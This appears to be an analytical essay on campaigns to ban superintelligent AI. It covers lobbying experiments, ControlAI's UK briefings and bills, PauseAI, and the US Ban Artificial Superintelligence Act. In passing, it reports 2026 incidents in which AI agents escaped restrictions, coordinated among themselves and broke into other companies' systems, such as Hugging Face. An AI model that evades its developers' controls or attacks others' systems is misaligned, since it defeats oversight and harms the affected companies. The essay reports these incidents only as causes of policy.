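Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report that result in *The Limits of Lobbying*, then test whether lobbyists could do as well. Their first trial covered 81 members and 16 veterans' bills in the same Southern legislature. A disabled veteran who had once interned there briefed 22 of the 24 legislators on his list, and a caucus staff member gave the same information to another group. The other three trials covered about 200 members each in a Northern legislature. Professional lobbyists for colleges sent information about budget items, and the researchers counted tweets of support. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues report.

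| Trial | Contact | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Briefing by citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| South, 2016 | Briefing by staff member | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
| North, 2016 | Research sheet by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| North, 2017 | Research report by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
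| North, 2018 | Email from association president | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | No useful interval |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. A large effect on these outcomes is unlikely given the trials, but most of the results are consistent with a gain of 1 or 2 points. In 2018 nobody in either group tweeted, which could still happen by chance if such emails persuaded as many as 3 percent of recipients on average.

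Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trusted a nonpartisan staff member more than a lobbyist, but their trial is weak evidence for this. The staff member's apparent gain of 10 points shrank to 4 after adjustment, because he had by chance been assigned more briefings on two popular bills, and the remaining effect may be zero. Zelizer's earlier trial is better evidence that staff briefings work.

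The college trials of 2016 and 2017 also tested less than their titles suggest. The lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, but only the treatment group also received the research. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding the research, not the effect of the request itself.

Camp and colleagues describe two other trials, which had mixed results. Yan (2020) found that telephone calls from an interest group's staff won no support for its bill, but found some evidence that constituents' calls did. Grose and colleagues (2022) had lobbyists approach legislative staff about an education budget item. The legislators those staff worked for became 12 points more likely to support the item publicly, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

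Constituents therefore have the better record as messengers, but the trials are few and small. Legislators are also under pressure from party leaders, reporters, donors and others, and Camp and colleagues note that these influences cannot all have large, independent and consistent effects. That is another reason to doubt that effects of 12 or 20 points are typical.

### Who gets a meeting

In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, a grassroots group emailed 191 US congressional offices to ask for meetings, describing the people who would attend as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Porter Magee reports that senior policymakers made themselves available to the donors three to four times more often, a statistically significant difference. The researchers' brief for the Scholars Strategy Network adds that the donors had no famous names or large gifts to mention.

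In earlier studies, congressional staff who filled in mock schedules favoured constituents and gave no significant advantage to people from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money. Those studies asked about somewhat different people, but staff may also be reluctant to favour donors when they know a researcher is watching. The real requests are better evidence of how offices behave.

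The citizen advocate in the Southern trial met face to face with 92 percent of the legislators on his list, but they were no more likely to support his bills. A group's briefing counts, including ControlAI's figures for the lawmakers it has briefed, measure its access to lawmakers rather than its effect on their votes.

### How many votes an effect moves

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100 members, all of whom vote, and 45 would support it without a campaign. A campaign that reached every member and had the same effect as the Michigan calls, 12 percentage points, would add 12 votes on average, and the bill would pass with 57.

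The campaign changes the result only when support would otherwise have been between 39 and 50 votes. If only 35 members had supported the bill, the same campaign would have brought it to 47 votes, too few to pass. If 55 had supported it, the bill would have passed anyway.

| Effect on each member contacted | Members contacted | Average votes gained | Original support at which the result changes |
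|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points, as in New Hampshire | 100 | 20 | 31 to 50 |
| 12 points, as in Michigan | 100 | 12 | 39 to 50 |
| 12 points | 50 | 6 | 45 to 50 |
| 3 points, a guess for a well-known dispute | 100 | 3 | 48 to 50 |

The gain is an average, so the result on any particular vote could be better or worse. An opposing campaign could also cancel the gain, and companies are most likely to pay for such a campaign when the vote looks close.

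New Hampshire's state Senate defeated smoke-free legislation by 12 votes to 11, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is…*, so one senator's change of mind would have reversed the result. The next year the Senate passed it by 17 to 7, after voters had replaced three opponents with supporters. The campaign's political arm had contacted voters in that election and naturally stressed the election's importance. Those three seats account for half of the six votes the legislation gained.

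*Writing Your Representatives* extends this reasoning to Congress, using voting records to estimate how often a small shift would change a result. Its median estimate is 2.2 million messages to change one outcome, with a 90 percent range from 810,000 to 17 million. The figure for Michigan's legislature is 17,000. These estimates assume that each message adds about the same amount, but the Michigan trial found no added benefit from calls beyond the smallest number tested. According to the essay, even sending millions of letters would not guarantee a result.

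### Messages that alarm people

A campaign has to recruit letter-writers before it can influence anyone, and the most persuasive message may not recruit the most people. Levine and Kline tested this with a climate group's list of 101,451 people. According to Porter Magee, some recipients got the group's usual email, while others also read that climate change threatened their food supply or their health. Both warnings shifted opinion towards the environmental side, but 15 percent fewer people signed a petition after the food warning, and 13 percent fewer after the health warning.

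Levine and Kline thought the threats made people feel short of resources and therefore less willing to give their time. In a second experiment, with 100,708 people, an email about current harm to health reduced signatures, while one about the health benefits of acting increased them. If warnings about AI work the same way, a book or advertisement could convince many readers and still make them less likely to act. AI is a different enough threat that this is only a possibility. Neither experiment measured what legislators did.

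Personal attention seems to help with recruitment. Hahrie Han worked with the 3,750 members of a health-reform group and found that 3.7 percent signed a pledge after a standard email, 8.9 percent when the email mentioned their past contact with the group, and 11 percent when it repeated their own words. Even with the most effective email, almost nine in ten members did not sign, which is close to what Olson would have expected.

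In Britain, researchers worked with People's Vote, the campaign against Brexit, to test emails asking supporters to lobby their legislators. On an LSE blog, they describe it as the first large academic experiment of its kind. It tested whether supporters write, so it cannot show whether members of Parliament change their votes.

### What nobody has randomized

Nearly all the trials with legislators took place in American states, where members represent far fewer people than a member of Congress and receive far less mail. The trials also dealt with bills that had already been introduced, and measured the result within weeks or months. An organization may have more influence earlier, when it helps write a bill or persuades a committee to consider it, but the trials involving lobbyists could not detect that influence.

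The trials also left out some of the most important people. In the first college trial, the lobbyist had to contact party leaders regardless, so the researchers excluded them from the random assignment. If a lobbyist's main achievement is to persuade a leader to schedule a vote, a trial of ordinary members will miss it.

The bills in these trials were mostly modest. Veterans' benefits, student aid and anti-bullying policies impose some costs, but none of the trials involved a ban on a technology that large companies were spending heavily to develop. *Writing Your Representatives* described ControlAI's form letter as raising a general concern about AI, not asking for a vote on a particular bill, so the trials are an even poorer guide to the letter's effect.

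Public-health researchers have randomly assigned towns to organizing campaigns, though no one has founded national advocacy organizations at random. The researchers matched 15 communities in Minnesota and western Wisconsin and randomly chose seven for a campaign against under-age drinking. Over two and a half years, according to Porter Magee, organizers held 1,518 one-on-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents, of whom 141 met monthly to lead the work. *Community Prevention of Young Adult Drinking and Associated Problems* reports that alcohol sales to minors fell by about 10 percent in bars and restaurants and 5 percent in liquor stores.

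A later trial in the Cherokee Nation followed the same model. *Prevention Trial in the Cherokee Nation* explains that the researchers hired a local organizer for each community in the campaign and helped residents form an action team. Purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 percentage points. In both trials the researchers supplied the organizers, much as a patron would, and the new groups had to persuade shopkeepers, police and local officials rather than a majority in a legislature.

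## ControlAI's campaign: briefings, signatures and a bill in the UK Parliament

Unlike the groups in the lobbying trials, ControlAI wants to stop the development of a technology altogether. It has mainly briefed British lawmakers one at a time and asked each for public support. It has recruited them quickly, and some have held debates, proposed an amendment and introduced a bill, but none of its proposals has become law.

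### From cold emails to parliamentary action

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 and still runs it. He previously worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The group wants governments to ban superintelligence because it believes such systems could cause human extinction.

The fullest account of ControlAI's British campaign is a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who acknowledge that they are not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft.

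ControlAI's campaign began with no parliamentary contacts, in December 2024 by one account and in November by ControlAI's own. Staff approached lawmakers they did not know and offered a private briefing on extinction risk. They then asked each lawmaker to sign a public statement, and afterwards to speak out and act in Parliament. About three of the group's 9 to 15 staff did this work in the UK. The group also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British, and online tools that help them write to politicians. It has started local chapters, but paid staff do most of the lobbying, much as McCarthy and Zald described.

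It is less clear who funds the campaign. In a summary of the group's results, Miotti, signing as Andrea (2026), calls the budget small "compared to the scale of the problem" but gives neither the amount nor the donors. A young group with up to 15 employees probably depends on patrons, as Walker would expect, but the summary doesn't establish that. The lack of a budget figure also undermines lgonza's conclusion that further donations would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, because lgonza's post compares staff numbers rather than costs.

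### What the signatories endorse

British lawmakers sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is milder than the group's own position. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It then praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The UK, it says, can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

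The statement does not call for a ban. It mentions a promise that the government itself had made. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, saying in July 2024 that ministers remained committed to AI legislation. A Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep its word, which is easier than opposing it. The mention of extinction may have put some people off, though the statement only reports what others have said about extinction.

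The signatures therefore can't be counted as votes for a ban, although some signatories do want one. On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill and to seek an international agreement while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Fewer Westminster lawmakers signed this letter than had signed the milder statement by May.

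### The figures

By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed the statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza took the figures from ControlAI's reports, website and staff. ControlAI publishes the signatories' names, so outsiders can check this total more easily than its count of briefings.

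The total seems to have changed little over the summer, despite July's news that AI agents had attacked other companies' systems. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) put it at more than 125 at the end of July, and Sobel still wrote "over 125" shortly before he introduced his bill. Perhaps ControlAI had already reached the most willing lawmakers, or perhaps nobody had updated the round number.

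lgonza reports more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of about 48.5 percent. The rate covers only lawmakers who did not support the cause before they met ControlAI, and leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting. If all 160 meetings had been with different, unconvinced lawmakers, they would have produced about 78 signatures. On those figures, more than a third of the signatories probably signed without a briefing having changed their minds.

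Persuading nearly half of a group of strangers is still a good result, but lawmakers already worried about AI were probably more likely to accept a meeting. The rate also excludes those who ignored the invitation. In the Southern trial of lobbying, a citizen advocate's meetings won no detectable support for his bills. ControlAI did get signatures, but signing a general statement commits a politician to less than supporting a particular bill does.

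Constituents' emails produced few signatures by comparison. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. This estimate could miss lawmakers who agreed to a briefing because voters had written to them. But most of the emails were sent after mid-2025, so emails cannot explain the campaign's early progress.

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

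lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment was "at or near the top", with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The table uses their figures.

| Campaign | What people agreed to | Number | Period | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement calling for AI regulation | 125 lawmakers, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | About 3 |
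| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against climate policies | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
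| Results UK | Membership of cross-party groups | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | A pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | A pledge for voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown |

According to the post, Zero Hour is the closest match and gained about 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI's 125 signatories in 16 months work out at about 94 a year, twice as fast. But Zero Hour's total includes only Westminster, where ControlAI gained about 70 a year, or about 66 because December 2024 to early May 2026 is nearer 17 months than 16. Any campaign that lasts five years will have signed up its easiest supporters early, so a fair comparison would use Zero Hour's first 17 months.

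ControlAI also looks less unusual when campaigns are compared by staff time. It gained about 22 Westminster signatories per year of one parliamentary employee's time, while Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had two such employees or one. Zero Hour also had volunteers and some 75,000 registered supporters, so staff time doesn't capture all of its effort. Even so, by the post's own figures, at least one comparable campaign managed with fewer parliamentary staff than ControlAI.

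Measured by the number of MPs who signed up, the People's Pledge was much faster, gaining 87 in a year while ControlAI gained about 46 in 17 months. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum. The best argument in ControlAI's favour is that it had none of these advantages. The post is probably right that few MPs had thought about superintelligence before ControlAI contacted them.

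Two other choices in the paper favour ControlAI. The paper says that ControlAI signed up 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, slightly more than the 6.8 percent of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. But its 125 signatories are 8.9 percent of about 1,400 people, roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone, and 32 of the signatories are from other legislatures. Without those 32, the share falls to about 6.6 percent. The paper also rates ControlAI's request as "high" in difficulty, the same as Zero Hour's, although Zero Hour asks lawmakers to support a specific bill.

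Comparing ControlAI with well-known and fairly successful campaigns works against it, since most campaigns to win over Parliament are probably slower.

### How the Big Ask became an act

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005 to demand a law requiring the government to cut emissions. lgonza says that about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and that the coalition included more than 100 organizations. Eventually, 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the Commons, signed an early day motion, which lets members record an opinion but has no legal effect and rarely leads to a debate.

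The signatures led to a law because the government adopted the proposal. About 18 months after the campaign began, ministers put a Climate Change Bill in the Queen's Speech, the government's list of planned legislation. The bill then had parliamentary time and the governing party's votes, and it became the Climate Change Act in November 2008 with almost unanimous support.

The campaign probably made that decision easier by showing ministers that most MPs would support a bill and that many voters cared. But politicians already broadly accepted that climate change was a problem, so the government may have had its own reasons to act. The post was comparing campaigns rather than investigating that one, and it includes no evidence from the ministers who made the decision.

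ControlAI's signatories include about 7 percent of MPs. Zero Hour has 192 MPs, about four times as many, and is still campaigning for its bill. To follow the Big Ask's route, ControlAI would need ministers to adopt its proposal, but it has had far less contact with ministers than the AI industry has.

### Meetings with ministers

Official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025 show at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI, by the post's count. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 such meetings, about five a week, and none with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total.

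According to the analysis, this is not a like-for-like comparison, because companies concentrate on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers. It also describes meeting companies as part of a minister's job, not evidence of undue influence. The count is a minimum, since it excludes informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. The comparison is also between a whole industry and a single small group, and many of the meetings may have been about investment or data centres rather than safety rules.

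ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office at least once, and says it also gave the office a draft bill.

### Two debates in the Lords

ControlAI's supporters obtained two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a signatory, opened the first on 8 January. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Baroness Cass, another signatory, agreed with nearly everything he said but feared there might be less time to act than the five years he had allowed. The minister replied by describing the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

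Lord Hunt of Kings Heath secured the second debate, on 29 January, by asking what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, both thanked ControlAI for its support, so the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) is better evidence of the group's involvement than ControlAI's own reports.

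Of the ten members who spoke before the minister, five, including Hunt and Foster, broadly favoured a moratorium or prohibition, and the other five doubted that one was achievable or desirable. ControlAI's list of signatories includes four of the first group and none of the second. Baroness Neville-Jones would have liked a moratorium but thought it impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable and proposed an ethics commission and legal powers for the institute. Lord Markham thought superintelligence would be easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, and worried more about North Korea developing it first than about the West developing it.

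The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation". A debate of this kind ends without a vote, so it committed nobody to anything. But it made the government answer the question in public and critics of a moratorium explain what they would do instead.

### An emergency shutdown power

For its next attempt, ControlAI helped write an amendment to a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and Sobel proposed it on 18 March 2026. This was a sensible choice because government bills get time for debate and usually pass, and an amendment doesn't need its own slot in the parliamentary timetable.

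The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened severe harm to infrastructure, national security or human life. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including the Conservative former science minister George Freeman, but the government did not.

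On 3 June, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* still listed the amendment as awaiting a decision. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It evidently did not add the power, because Lord Clement-Jones proposed a version of it in the Lords that September. Mondaq reports that the government had by then rejected the idea of a kill switch.

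ControlAI and Sobel had the text of their proposal ready four months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Advocates should prepare for a policy window this way, according to Kingdon. The incident drew attention to the proposal but had not persuaded ministers to accept it.

### The superintelligence bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. This section describes the bill as it appears in ControlAI's own draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The text before Parliament may differ in detail.

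The draft's definition of superintelligence, which rests on the harm a system could do, might cover very few systems on its own. Most of the draft's practical force comes from its rules on three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources** are measurable inputs such as computing power. The Home Secretary could require major suppliers to keep a register of who uses it, how much and for what.
- **Skills** are an AI system's abilities to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money, or develop weapons and other dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction.
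- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, AI systems that carry out AI research largely on their own.

Developing superintelligence intentionally or recklessly would be a crime. Deliberately and materially improving one of the listed skills would count as helping to develop it. A company in London that trained a model to break into computer networks by itself could therefore face prosecution long before it had built anything superintelligent. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

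The recklessness offence could apply even more widely. If a company's work had materially improved one of the skills, even by accident, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. But training that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking, so much ordinary development could come close to being an offence.

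An individual could receive up to life in prison, and a company could receive a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the model and normally order its destruction. Inspectors could test a company's systems without letting the company watch. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law.

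The ban would not apply to work carried out wholly abroad. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, but American companies could continue this work at home. To address this, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject. This partly answers Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium, but the British ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, even without an international agreement.

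Some of the drafting still needs work. The penalty for ignoring required precautions refers to section 13(7), which is about reviewing an official assessment, but the offence is in section 13(9). MPs could easily correct this in committee if the bill got that far.

### Why the bill is unlikely to pass

Sobel's motion took the bill through first reading, a formality at which MPs do not debate the text. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but it was twelfth on that day's list, and opponents of private members' bills can use up the time with long speeches. A bill that MPs don't reach in time can go forward only if nobody objects, and government whips usually object to bills that ministers don't support.

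Sobel's bill does not seem to have had its debate, so it has probably not gone past first reading. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate due the next day as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That would be wrong if MPs had debated the bill five days earlier. MPs had discussed AI safety in December 2025, but in Westminster Hall, the Commons' secondary debating room.

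ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026) describes a housing bill that also stopped at second reading that month. Its sponsor, Andrew George, had cross-party support but said ministers had blocked it. The parliamentary page for an earlier AI regulation bill, introduced in the Lords in March 2025, lists only a first reading.

The government has not ruled out acting. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree on how far any rules should go.

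If ministers do introduce such measures, ControlAI could reasonably claim some of the credit, because it had spent nearly two years raising the subject with lawmakers. But the summer's incidents would explain the measures at least as well, and the government had promised AI legislation before the campaign began.

Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and one of ControlAI's signatories, obtained a November debate in the main chamber and planned to use it to call for binding rules and restrictions on runaway AI. But backbench debates do not oblige the government to legislate.

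### Canada and Germany

ControlAI is repeating the method abroad, including in the United States. In March 2026 it had one employee in Canada and one in Germany, and Andrea reported that month that the two had together briefed more than 100 lawmakers. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* goes further than the British one by calling on Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. By June it listed 13 supporters, one of whom signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. The list may be shorter than the British one because the demand is stronger, but the Canadian campaign was also much newer.

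Miotti says the group's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, at which he and a colleague testified. But the ethics committee's study of AI is based on a motion from 17 September 2025 (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), and, based on lgonza's figures, ControlAI appears to have begun its Canadian outreach only about a month earlier. If this was one of the inquiries Miotti meant, ControlAI more likely influenced the choice of witnesses than the decision to study AI.

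## PauseAI, the 2025 book and the US bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI's paid staff brief lawmakers in private, while PauseAI depends more on volunteers who demonstrate outside AI companies and write to their representatives. Either group, or the readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, could have contributed to the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Incidents that summer, in which AI systems broke into several companies' computers, could also have contributed.

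### Protesters and volunteers

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems. The group held its first protest that May, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI US, a separate organization run by Holly Elmore, holds protests in American cities and encourages volunteers to lobby Congress. Volunteers therefore do more of the work than in the professional model McCarthy and Zald described.

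PauseAI's best-documented success with politicians came in Britain. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed an open letter from PauseAI's British branch. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety promise by releasing a model without details of its safety testing. A mainly volunteer group can evidently recruit lawmakers too, but the letter, like ControlAI's British statement, asked only for an earlier promise to be kept.

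Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) describes dozens of people marching between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March 2026. They wanted company leaders to commit publicly to a conditional pause. A group called Stop the AI Race organized the march, not PauseAI, though PauseAI makes similar demands.

Six months later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all spoke in favour of a slower pace, according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, an article from the Miami public radio station WLRN. By then some of their models had attacked other companies' systems, and those attacks are a much more likely reason for the statements than a march by a few dozen people.

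### Readers and pledges

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was about 25 years old when the book came out. Its co-founder, Yudkowsky, and its president, Soares, wrote the book partly to find people who would act on its warning. The book soon reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

The book's website asks readers to contact their elected representatives and to pledge to march in Washington. The march will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign. This condition addresses the fear that hardly anyone else will turn up, which is one reason people stay at home. It doesn't solve Olson's free-rider problem, because a reader who expects 100,000 others to march can still leave it to them.

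Sales figures don't show how many readers became campaigners. Fewer than 2 percent of the people who bought *The Population Bomb* joined Zero Population Growth. At that rate, 100,000 copies would produce fewer than 2,000 members. MIRI might get pledges from a larger share of readers, since signing a pledge is easier than paying dues, but the number of pledges would not show how many people marched.

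A fair estimate of the book's effect would require knowing how many readers called a legislator or joined a group, and how many of them would have done so anyway. The second number could be large, since many early buyers had probably followed Yudkowsky's work for years. In Levine and Kline's climate experiments, more alarming emails persuaded people but got fewer of them to sign a petition, which is another reason for some caution.

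### What the US bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause on somewhat less powerful systems.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the US bill's two tests for superintelligence are whether a system outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and whether it can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

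The bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists examples including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception example might cover many chatbots already on sale, since they sometimes mislead their users. The ban's scope would therefore depend heavily on how the regulator interpreted it.

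The pause would cover "advanced" systems, generally those trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would reach the threshold in about 12 days. Large AI companies can easily do this, but most universities and start-ups cannot. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

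According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one they had not yet released. Systems already on the market could apparently stay there as long as they were not changed.

The pause would start immediately and, with no fixed end date, last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The bill's effect would depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the department's head. A president could try to shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and accepting weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

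After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders's office compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says means cancelling a company's charter and forcing it to dissolve permanently.

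The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use measures such as export controls. But the domestic pause would not require an international agreement first.

### Three weeks of changes

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, before it was ready. They called it "forthcoming legislation" in a press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

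The definition of superintelligence became narrower before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. Their early summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to a copy of the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

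This difference could matter a great deal. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI able to match people at most mental work. If he was right, the early wording could have banned a product already on sale, while the later wording probably would not have, at least under the first test.

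An outside group may have asked for that change. A record of who commented on the drafts would be better evidence of influence than endorsements, because it could link a particular request to a particular change in the text.

### Who shaped the bill

The dates rule out some explanations for the decision to propose a ban.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | MIRI's leaders publish their book; two senators introduce a bill to evaluate advanced AI |
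| February to June 2026 | Sanders gives a Senate speech on AI, then proposes a halt to new data centres and a public fund financed by AI companies |
| July and August 2026 | News spreads of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
| 12 September 2026 | The head of Anthropic calls for slower development, and several rivals agree |
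| 15 September 2026 | Both sponsors speak at the Future of Life Institute's conference |
| 23 and 24 September 2026 | They introduce the bill, with endorsements from AI company employees |

The sponsors explained the bill by pointing to the summer's incidents. In their September announcement, they described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. They quoted some of the messages, including "We should obey collective", and also cited cases at Anthropic and Meta.

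Sanders's office then presented the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the promise each had made to stop or pause development if its technology became too dangerous.

The incidents are a more convincing cause of the bill because lawmakers other than its sponsors also responded to them. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited the escapes in September when they asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills. According to WLRN, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the attack on Hugging Face when they announced a bill to track and control AI agents. Because the same incidents helped produce very different proposals, they can explain why lawmakers wanted to act but are a weaker explanation for why Sanders and Casar chose a ban.

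Sanders had also been worried about AI before the incidents. In February 2026 he told the Senate that the world was at the start of its most profound technological revolution (Sanders, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 25 March he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed a law protecting the public from AI. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) begins with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders.

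The September bill could have been the protective law that Sanders was asking for in March. He might eventually have proposed something like it without the incidents, but they gave him a concrete reason to restrict AI systems rather than data centers. The General Motors scandal, by contrast, came after the administration had sent Congress a car-safety bill.

Kingdon would have expected a finished proposal to be ready when the incidents opened a policy window. Sanders and Casar had only a summary on 3 September and took nearly three more weeks to introduce the text, though they could borrow from earlier bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial online copy of congressional bills, that bill already defined artificial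 superintelligence and used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The new bill's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, which the European Union's AI Act also uses to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would have created a testing program in the Department of Energy and asked it to develop options for regulation. The bill came less than two weeks after MIRI's book, too soon for a campaign by the book's readers to have produced it.

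The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, plausibly influenced the bill, though this is unproven. In October 2025, well before the bill, it published a prominent statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, its Pro-Human Assembly brought the bill's sponsors together with union leaders, Republicans and AI experts. The assembly took place twelve days after the announcement, so it cannot explain the decision to propose a bill, but it could have affected the final wording or the choice of allies.

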